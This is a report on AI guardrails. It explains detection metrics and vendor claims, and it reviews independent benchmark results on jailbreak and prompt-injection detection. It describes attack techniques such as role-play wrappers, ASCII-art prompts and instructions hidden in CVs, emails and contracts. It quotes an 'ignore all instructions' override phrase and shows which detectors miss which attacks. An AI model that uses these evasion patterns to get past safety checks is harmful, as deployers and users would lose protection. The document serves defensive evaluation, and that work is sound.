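# Checkbox claims for AI safety tools and the error rates that could replace them

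## What these tools do and how their errors are counted

A guardrail is a tool outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and flags or blocks some of them. Companies that use language models to build products such as customer-service chatbots or assistants that answer email buy guardrails or turn on the ones their cloud provider offers. Vendors also sell guardrails as filters, AI firewalls and supervision systems. Every guardrail makes two kinds of error, letting some attacks through and blocking some harmless use.

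Guardrails are separate from the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests on its own. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, explains that training shapes the model's behaviour, while a guardrail is an external checkpoint that a company can change without changing the model. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the guardrail, which affects how errors are counted. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it pass and the model then produces harmful content. The share of attacks that get past an input guardrail is therefore at least as high as the share that produce harmful content, so a buyer can't substitute one figure for the other.

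### Where a guardrail sits

The simplest guardrail checks each prompt before it reaches the model. A guardrail can also check the model's answer before the user sees it. Agents are models that act through tools, which are software functions that search the web, open a file or send money. Tool use adds more places to check. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets customers scan at four points: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output.

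The customer has to configure each point. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violent content in the user's input and the final output, but not in tool calls or tool responses. The underlying model's guardrail doesn't cover those two, because the agent's guardrail replaces it entirely, so "detects violent content" is true at only two of the four points.

Some guardrails read the model's internal state while it computes. Wang and colleagues include these in their survey, but a company renting a closed model over the internet can't use them because it has no access to the model's internals.

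### What the main kinds look for

Content filters look for harmful material. OpenAI offers developers a free one that sorts text into 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing crimes. A filter's performance can vary a good deal between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists scores ranging from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect.

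Jailbreak detectors look for prompts written to make a model produce content it should refuse. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, swap letters for digits or write it in a language the model handles poorly. Tests differ on whether a detector should flag jailbreak attempts or harmful requests. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a guardrail that targets attempts to manipulate the model rather than harmful content in general. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent benchmark of 33 guardrails, labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. It therefore counts flagging such a prompt as an error, while a test of manipulation attempts might count it as a success.

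Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It is often hidden in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request. For example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the agent prepares two tool calls, a weather lookup and a wire transfer to an unknown recipient. The guardrail compares both calls with the request and stops the agent because the transfer is unrelated. It checks again after a tool has run, and would catch a weather report that also contained the user's bank balance.

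Other guardrails look for personal data, such as names and card numbers, and block or mask it. Still others look for unsupported statements. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that compares the model's answer with a source document. If the document gives Tokyo as the capital of Japan and the model answers "London", the filter gives the answer a low score and can block it.

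### Rules, trained classifiers and models as judges

Fixed rules are the oldest method. A rule can find a card number by its pattern of digits and check it with a checksum, a calculation that genuine card numbers pass and most random digits fail. Names have no such pattern, so Microsoft's *Presidio*, a toolkit for finding personal data, combines rules with a model trained to recognize names. Microsoft warns users that it cannot guarantee Presidio will find all personal data.

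A trained classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled. Most are small models built for this one job, and OpenAI's content filter is of this type. The alternative is to prompt a general language model to judge whether a conversation contains a jailbreak and state its confidence. A general model needs no special training, but it is usually slower. On content moderation, Waibl and colleagues found that the median specialised guardrail ran about five times faster than the median general model. OpenAI's jailbreak check, which uses a general model as judge, took a median of 1.5 seconds on the default model and 7.4 seconds on GPT-5. A chatbot that waits for the result adds that time to every message.

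### From a score to a decision

Suppose a user sets up a role-play over several messages and then tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions. OpenAI uses a case like this to show what its jailbreak guardrail returns. The guardrail sends the latest message, along with up to ten turns of the conversation, to the judging model, which returns a confidence of 0.85. The developer has set the flagging threshold at 0.7, so the guardrail flags the prompt, and the application can replace the model's answer with a refusal. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.9, the same prompt with the same score would have gone through.

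The score is the detector's own rating, and it doesn't guarantee that 85 of every 100 prompts rated 0.85 are jailbreaks. An application can block a flagged item, log it, or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to treat its content scores as signals for their own policy. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the model behind the scores, so developers may need to reset a threshold that suited last year's version.

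Many products label their thresholds with words instead of numbers, and two companies that both set their filter to "Low" may have done opposite things. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter strength of "Low" blocks only content that the classifier rates harmful with high confidence, which makes it the most permissive setting short of none. In Microsoft's system, "Low" is the severity at which flagging starts, so it catches the most, although Microsoft contradicts its own description by labelling that setting "least restrictive". Unless the customer changes the default, Microsoft filters content of medium severity and above and lets low-severity content pass. Unlike most detectors, AWS's check for unsupported statements uses a low score to indicate a problem, so raising the threshold blocks more.

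### Four outcomes and six measures

Testing a guardrail's decisions requires running it on items whose correct labels are already known. In an invented example, a guardrail with its threshold at 0.7 classifies a test set of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks and 900 are ordinary requests. Each prompt falls into one of four cells.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
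| **Jailbreak** | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| **Ordinary request** | 27 false positives (FP) | 873 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts. The formulas below are standard, and most of them appear side by side in Chicco and Jurman (2020), *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
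|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of harmful items that the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful items that the tool lets through | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 27 / 900 = 3% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 107 = 75% |
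| Accuracy | Share of all items that the tool gets right | (TP + TN) / all items | 953 / 1,000 = 95.3% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 207 = 0.77 |

The names for these rates vary by field, which makes vendors' documents harder to compare. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) lists recall, sensitivity, hit rate and true positive rate as names for what this report calls the detection rate. Wang and colleagues call the miss rate the "pass guardrail rate". Specificity, another common term, is one minus the false-positive rate.

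Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. In the example, the guardrail flags only 3% of ordinary requests, yet a quarter of its flags are wrong because ordinary requests outnumber jailbreaks nine to one. Attacks may be far rarer in real traffic, which would lower precision further.

All six measures depend on the test set's labels being correct, but Foody warns that labels often contain errors. He cites medical research in which experts disagreed on up to 25% of cases, and shows that even small labelling errors can badly distort the measured rates. Whoever labels the test set must also use judgement to decide, for example, whether a request for a villain's speech in a thriller is harmful.

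### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold can only add flags. Some of the new flags will fall on jailbreaks that scored just below the old threshold, and others on ordinary requests with similar scores. The next table shows results for the same invented guardrail on the same 1,000 prompts at four thresholds, and for two tools that do no detecting.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
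|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | none | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 1% | 86% | 94.6% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 3% | 75% | 95.3% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90.0% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 30% | 26% | 72.7% | 0.42 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10.0% | 0.18 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of detection rate and false-positive rate that one threshold produces. A vendor of this guardrail could truthfully advertise either 97% detection or a 1% false-positive rate, but no threshold achieves both. At 97% detection it flags 270 of the 900 ordinary requests, and at a 1% false-positive rate it misses 45 of the 100 jailbreaks. Real tools can fall near the bottom of such a table. Waibl and colleagues measured one commercial jailbreak detector that caught 95.3% of attacks and flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

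Researchers often plot all of a tool's operating points as an ROC curve and report the area under it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It summarizes a detector reasonably well, but a buyer runs the tool at one point on the curve, and that point can be poor or missing. The default model for OpenAI's jailbreak guardrail has an area of 0.928, but OpenAI reports a detection rate of zero for it at a false-positive rate of 1%.

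OpenAI's other figures suggest why. On a sample that was half jailbreaks, precision was 0.968 at detection rates of both 80% and 90%, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. At 95% detection, precision dropped to 0.500, the same as flagging everything would give. The guardrail seems to have about one usable operating point, probably because the judging model returns only a few round scores, so most changes to the threshold make no difference.

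### Why accuracy misleads

At a threshold of 0.5, the invented guardrail catches 90 of 100 jailbreaks and has an accuracy of 90.0%. The tool that flags nothing has the same accuracy, because 900 of the 1,000 prompts are ordinary requests and it gets all of them right. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were jailbreaks, flagging nothing would give an accuracy of 99%. Chicco and Jurman describe the general case, in which a classifier that always picks the larger class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data.

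The effect reverses when attacks dominate, as they do in some test sets. Waibl and colleagues built their set of direct requests from 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. A tool that flagged every prompt would be 79% accurate on it, with an F1 of 0.88. F1 is misleading here because its formula leaves out true negatives, the harmless requests that a tool correctly leaves alone. Waibl and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately.

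Chicco and Jurman would replace accuracy and F1 with another single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Foody disputes that it is safe, because in his simulations a classifier no better than a coin toss could have a fairly high coefficient when the labels contained errors. A simpler objection to any single score is that a missed attack and a blocked customer do different amounts of harm, so someone choosing a guardrail needs to see both rates to weigh them.

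A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain or inspect it, so when a customer or regulator asks what prevents misuse, the guardrail is often the main safeguard it can cite. Waibl and colleagues call guardrails "the operational base of every safety claim a deployer can make". If the guardrail misses one jailbreak in five, the company is relying on the model's own refusals to stop the ones it misses.

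## What a "yes" on a vendor's feature list promises

A vendor that ticks "prompt injection" on a feature list states that its product has some function aimed at prompt injection. Most feature lists omit how often the function works. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, compiled a feature table for 13 guardrails available in the summer of 2024. The makers of all 13 claimed to defend against prompt injection.

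Palit and Woods knew of no formal study of the market, so they searched Google, GitHub, Reddit and other sites for products, asked three chatbots for suggestions and checked the event guides of security conferences. They kept add-on products that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and left out attack tools and stand-alone classifiers such as Meta's Prompt Guard. Nine of the 13 products were proprietary and four were open source. Their feature list drew on attack taxonomies from NIST, the US standards agency, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Palit and Woods read each product's website, documentation and brochures, and for each feature entered a tick if the maker claimed it, a cross if the product lacked it and a dash if they found no information. Some proprietary products had no technical documentation, so they relied on press releases instead.

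| Claimed feature | Ticks | Crosses | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against prompt injection | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence against leaks of personal data | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Defence against jailbreaks | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Scanning of the model's output | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Defence against leaks of the operator's instructions | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Explanation of each decision | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The first three rows contain no crosses, so they barely help a buyer choose between products. But when Palit and Woods ran seven of the products on the same prompts, detection rates ranged from 22% to 84%, counting only the better of the two scanners in one toolkit. Documentation can also be wrong about simpler things than detection. The documentation for Rebuff, one of the open-source tools, listed two databases to choose from, but only the paid one was available.

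The format is still in use. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), a product directory last updated on 20 November 2026, describes 17 guardrails by what they block and gives no error rates. Every entry is labelled "Lab: pending", which suggests that the directory plans to test the products but has no results yet. The only performance figure is Lasso Security's report that its new engine takes under five milliseconds per decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *Lakera Guard*, one of the products in the 2024 table, has an empty section for benchmark results.

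### Four kinds of claim

Vendors sometimes go beyond a tick and state a figure. On 16 September 2025, two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Check Point, announced deals to buy the guardrail makers Pangea and Lakera, respectively. CrowdStrike (2025) said Pangea's product had "up to 99 percent efficacy" against prompt injection, jailbreaks and "malicious entities". Check Point (2025) reported that Lakera's product had detection rates above 98 percent and false positives below 0.5 percent. In the legal market, LexisNexis advertised citations that were "100% hallucination-free", a hallucination being false information that a model presents as fact.

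| Kind of claim | Example | What a buyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tick | "Prompt injection: yes" | What share of attacks does it catch, and of which types? How much harmless use does it block? |
| Absolute | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" (LexisNexis) | What does the vendor count as a failure? Has anyone outside the company looked for one? |
| Ceiling | "Up to 99 percent efficacy" (CrowdStrike) | What does "efficacy" measure? What is the typical result, and the worst? What is the false-positive rate? |
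| Pair of rates, no named test | Detection above 98%, false positives below 0.5% (Check Point) | Which attacks and which harmless prompts did the test use? At what threshold? Who ran it? |

A vendor can truthfully tick a box for a feature that covers very little. Palit and Woods give the example of a CV containing an instruction for the model to select the candidate, written in white text that a recruiter can't see. A product that inspects only what the user types could get a tick for prompt injection without checking the CV.

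CrowdStrike's claim of "up to 99 percent" efficacy would be true of a product that reached 99 percent on one category of attack and 60 percent on all the others. CrowdStrike doesn't define "efficacy". If it means the detection rate, the figure needs a false-positive rate, which CrowdStrike doesn't give. If it means accuracy, a tool that flags nothing could match the figure where attacks are rare. A footnote attributes the figures to "internal benchmark testing on GPU-based edge deployment" but doesn't identify the prompts, so a buyer can't repeat the test. A buyer's own test couldn't contradict the claim either, because any lower result is consistent with "up to 99 percent".

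Check Point's claim is better because it gives both error rates. On the 1,000 prompts of the invented example, with 100 jailbreaks and 900 ordinary requests, it would mean fewer than two missed jailbreaks and fewer than five false alarms. An outside tester could contradict a claim that specific. But Check Point doesn't name the test, so it could attribute a poor result on another test to harder prompts. Palit and Woods measured a detection rate of about 50% for Lakera's 2024 version on their own attacks. Without knowing Check Point's test, nobody can tell whether the product has since improved or the prompts were easier. Check Point also doesn't state whether one threshold produced both rates, or whether they hold in all of the more than 100 languages it advertises support for in the same press release.

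### How "hallucination-free" held up

A single failure disproves an absolute claim. The clearest test of such claims comes from legal research tools. Their vendors, like guardrail vendors, were selling protection against a known failure of AI to customers who could not easily check whether it worked. The tools retrieve documents from a legal database and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

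Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

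The researchers pasted each question into each product and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no sources. To check the grading, another person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

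| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so retrieval helped. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate looks better than it is because the tool often gave no complete answer. Of the answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, nearly half were hallucinated. A guardrail can similarly improve one of its error rates by blocking more.

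LexisNexis's promise is consistent with these results if read narrowly. It covers only "linked legal citations", and a link can lead to a real case that has nothing to do with the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still count as hallucination-free by this standard.

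LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, more or less confirmed the narrow reading in a statement carried by Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). He said "linked" means that the user can follow a hyperlink and review the source. He added that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but he gave no figure. LexisNexis also used the study as advertising, promoting its lead over Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

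Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this was the wrong product for the task, then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study* (2024) reported that the Westlaw product hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest that one reason was the length of Westlaw's answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more room for at least one false statement.

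Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own testing showed about 90% accuracy. He thought the study had included types of question that customers rarely ask. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose. They don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. The everyday rate is therefore uncertain, but the absolute claim fails either way, because even Thomson Reuters found roughly one answer in ten inaccurate. That fits with "nearly zero" hallucinations only if "hallucination" means something narrower, such as an invented case, and Magesh and colleagues found executives at the company using the word in both a narrow and a broad sense.

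The products have changed since early 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025, and advises caution in applying its results now. But in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The authorities in the brief were real, so a vendor using the narrow definition could still have called the brief's citations hallucination-free. Neither one brief nor the 2024 study can establish an error rate for the newer CoCounsel product.

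### Why such claims survive

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the underlying problem using the example of used cars, where sellers know the quality and buyers don't. Suppose a good guardrail costs a vendor $100,000 a year and is worth $120,000 to a buyer, while a poor one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and thinks each equally likely, will pay at most the average value of $85,000. That doesn't cover the cost of the good guardrail, so its vendor either leaves the market or cuts quality. The buyer ends up with a poor product, although both sides would have gained from trading the good one.

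Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied this kind of reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), a report by the Debate Security project based on about 100 interviews, also compared the market for security products to Akerlof's.

A company can run a bad guardrail for a long time without noticing, because the guardrail treats any attack it misses like an ordinary request. A month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked or that every attack got through. False positives are easier to notice because blocked users complain. Customer feedback may therefore push a vendor to reduce false positives but give it little reason to catch more attacks.

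Some procurement forms ask whether a product detects prompt injection and accept only yes or no. A vendor whose product catches 40% of attacks can truthfully answer yes, and so can one whose product catches 95%. A vendor that volunteers "83% on our hardest test" may even look worse than a competitor that ticks the box.

Independent testers could supply the missing information, but they need access to the products. Palit and Woods could download the four open-source tools. They had to ask for trial or limited access to the nine proprietary ones, and their results cover only three of those: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Azure Prompt Shield. The other six had the same tick for prompt injection, but the study includes no test of that claim.

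Legal research vendors have also been able to keep results private. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Its *VLAIR* (2025) comparison reported accuracy of 78% to 81% for three legal tools and 80% for ChatGPT on 200 research questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors with poor results are the most likely to withdraw, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

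Some contracts restrict what customers can do with their own tests. CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions*, which cover all its products unless the customer has another agreement, forbid "competitive benchmarking" and publishing "any performance data", though customers may compare products for internal use. Its *Software Terms of Use*, which cover the program that customers install on their computers, contain the same ban and a similar exception for purchasing decisions. They also disclaim any guarantee that CrowdStrike will find all threats. A buyer under these terms can check "up to 99 percent" privately but can't publish the result, so the next buyer has to repeat the test.

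Terms vary between vendors. The restrictions in section 4.1 of Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) don't mention benchmarking, but customers on a pilot may use the service only for internal evaluation. According to Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access. This limited how many questions they could run, but they were still able to publish.

Vendors with good products have a reason to allow outside testing, since it is one way to justify a higher price. Lakera gave Palit and Woods free access, which they took as a sign of openness to scrutiny. Dahn encouraged customers to compare Westlaw with its competitors and proposed that vendors and researchers build shared benchmarks. Such offers help buyers most when the vendor agrees to publication before seeing the results.

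### When a checkbox is enough

Checkboxes work well for functions that a product either has or lacks, such as scanning outputs, keeping logs or running on the customer's own servers. Palit and Woods gave Azure Prompt Shield and Lakera Guard crosses for output scanning. In 2024, a company that needed to check its model's answers could have dropped both from its shortlist without testing them. These answers go out of date, though. The November 2026 directory lists output screening among the functions of Lakera's product, now sold as Check Point AI Guardrails. A dash in the table also needs a follow-up question, because the product may have a function that the vendor hasn't documented.

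Feature lists also take less work than testing. Two researchers filled in a table for 13 products from public documents, whereas Magesh and colleagues graded about 800 answers by hand to compare three products and GPT-4. A buyer with 17 candidates can't test them all to that standard, and a feature list is a sensible way to narrow the field to three or four.

A badly chosen number can also mislead a buyer more than a tick. As a baseline, Palit and Woods prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each message as malicious or benign. It had the highest accuracy on their main test, 84.8%, ahead of every guardrail, but it also flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy was still high because about three-quarters of the test prompts were attacks. A buyer who ranked the products by accuracy would have picked one that Palit and Woods considered unusable, while a buyer with only a column of ticks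 would have known they still had to choose.

This is a good argument against publishing a single score, but not for preferring ticks to a pair of error rates. The false-positive rate alone would have revealed the problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo. After a buyer uses the feature list to rule out products that lack a necessary function, the remaining products will mostly have the same ticks. To choose between them, the buyer needs both error rates and a description of the test that produced them.

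## What independent tests of guardrails have found

The broadest independent comparison of guardrails is BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November. They are from Graz University of Technology, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the research programme SPAR. None of them sells a guardrail, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the project a grant.

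The researchers tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Nineteen were specialised guardrails, and the other 14 were general language models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to judge whether a text was harmful. They tested each specialised guardrail only on its main task, except for Lakera Guard. The table shows the systems with the highest detection rates on each task, with a few general models for comparison on the last two.

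| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
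| | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.11 |
| | PolyGuard-Qwen | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.24 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| | GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
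| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |

### Harmful content

The best specialised guardrails catch about the same share of harmful content as the best general models, and are faster. Costs depend mostly on how a company runs the model. Qwen3Guard costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts if it handles them one at a time, but less than a cent in large batches.

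The test prompts cover 11 kinds of harm. Dolphin Mistral, another developer's uncensored variant of a model from the French company Mistral, wrote 380 of them. In the first run, Mistral's small Ministral 3B scored about 97%, far ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was picking up the style of a related model, so they had a model from outside the test reword the 380 prompts. Ministral then scored 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

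Qwen3Guard's lead depends on how its "controversial" label is counted. The researchers counted it as a flag. If they had counted it as a pass, the model's detection rate on prompts would have been 82.3%.

Some well-known filters did much worse than the leaders. OpenAI's free content filter caught 74.1% of the harmful prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught 18.3%. Catch rates also varied by type of harm. OpenAI's filter caught 95% of prompts about physical harm and 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. In a single run, Microsoft's Azure text filter caught 93% of sexual prompts and 7% of requests for help with hacking, which it doesn't seem to be built to detect.

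The false-positive rates near zero are probably a best case, because the researchers left out borderline prompts. *Safety-Flag* (2026), another comparison of general models with specialised guardrails, reports far more false alarms. Its general models flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. WildGuard, a specialised guardrail, flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. WildGuard's detection rate is similar in the two studies, at 92.5% in BELLS-O and 89.1% in *Safety-Flag*, but its false-positive rate in BELLS-O is only 0.3%. Llama Guard 3 and the larger ShieldGemma 9B flagged under 5% of harmless items in *Safety-Flag* but missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful ones, respectively.

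### Jailbreaks

To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues took 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests and disguised each one in several ways, drawing on 13 techniques. They added two public collections and attacks from an automated tool that combines techniques, for a total of 19,049 prompts, of which 1,945 were harmless.

The specialised detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4% on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, against 14.2% for the general models. Waibl and colleagues, who count flagging these requests as an error, think the detectors react to the form of an attack rather than to what the user wants.

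One weakness of the false-positive figures is that all 836 harmless prompts from the automated tool are variations on one sentence. The researchers' own set is better because its harmless prompts come from 100 different requests. On that set, Lakera Guard, PIGuard and LLM Guard still flagged 52% to 57% of the harmless prompts. Meta's two Prompt Guard models flagged only 12% to 13%, but they also caught fewer than one in five of the attacks.

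The median general model took 37 times as long as the median specialised detector, and a newer general model may not detect more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but caught about the same share of attacks. GPT-5.4 had fewer false positives than GPT-5.2 but also caught fewer attacks.

Almost none of the systems were good at detecting ASCII art prompts, in which the attacker draws the letters of a request out of keyboard characters. The median system caught 11.6% of them. LLM Guard caught them all, but it also flagged every harmless ASCII drawing.

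### Prompt injection

Specialised tools did best on prompt injection. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2% of attacks. These results come from two public datasets with 462 attacks in total. Nearly all of the gap comes from one dataset, where PIGuard caught 85.2% and the best general model caught 50.0%. On the other, PIGuard caught 99% and the best general model caught 96%.

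The general models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked them to look for harm. A hidden instruction to ignore the user and summarize a novel is a prompt injection, but it isn't harmful. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might narrow the gap.

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in legal contracts, suggests that they are right. Two Claude models, prompted to consider whom an instruction addresses and what effect it would have, both had lower false-positive rates than the best specialised guardrails and caught about four times as many of the attacks. But the cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, flagged 80% of a harmless control set on its own. When the stronger Opus 4.8 reviewed Haiku's flags, false positives on the control set fell to zero, and the pair caught 90% of attacks. This cost less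 than a sixth as much as running Opus on everything.

PIGuard's low false-positive rate may not hold on other data either. For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, tested ten free detectors on attacks hidden in emails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% in tables, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts. Another detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% in tables. Three others caught every attack but flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. The harmless examples were ordinary chatbot prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often these detectors would block genuine emails.

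### The earlier tests

BELLS-O replaced an earlier benchmark, BELLS. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used BELLS to compare specialised products with general models on 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Some of the products missed nearly all plainly harmful questions. LLM Guard caught none in nine of the 11 categories and 3.3% in each of the other two. Prompt Guard caught none in six categories and at most 20% in any. Lakera Guard caught an average of 66.5%, and GPT-4, when simply asked whether each prompt was harmful, caught an average of about 85%.

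These averages come from the paper's results by category. Its summary table appears to have two columns swapped, because the figures labeled as adversarial detection match the averages for direct questions.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect manipulation, and a direct question about building a bomb contains none, so the result doesn't show that they fail at that task. But it matters to a buyer who assumes that a product with a tick for "jailbreaks" will also stop direct requests for something harmful.

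Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse requires the broad abilities of a general model. BELLS-O, which shares an author with BELLS, revised that conclusion. It included many more specialised content filters, and the best of them matched the general models except on jailbreaks, where the general models still did better.

BELLS also found that models often answered requests that they had classified as harmful in a separate test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. This supports using a guardrail even with a capable model, and a company could block some harmful requests just by asking the same model to judge each prompt first.

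Palit and Woods, at the University of Edinburgh, tested guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks together. They wrote or generated 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts for four imaginary applications: a translator, a banking assistant, a database tool and a general chatbot. They ran each guardrail once on the user's prompt alone and once with the application's instructions in front of it.

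| Tool | Detection, prompt alone | False positives, prompt alone | Detection, with instructions | False positives, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | Timed out | Timed out |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 56.2% | 36.3% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 41.6% | 4.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 7.4% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
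| LangKit, similarity scanner | 21.8% | 9.9% | 45.3% | 14.8% |
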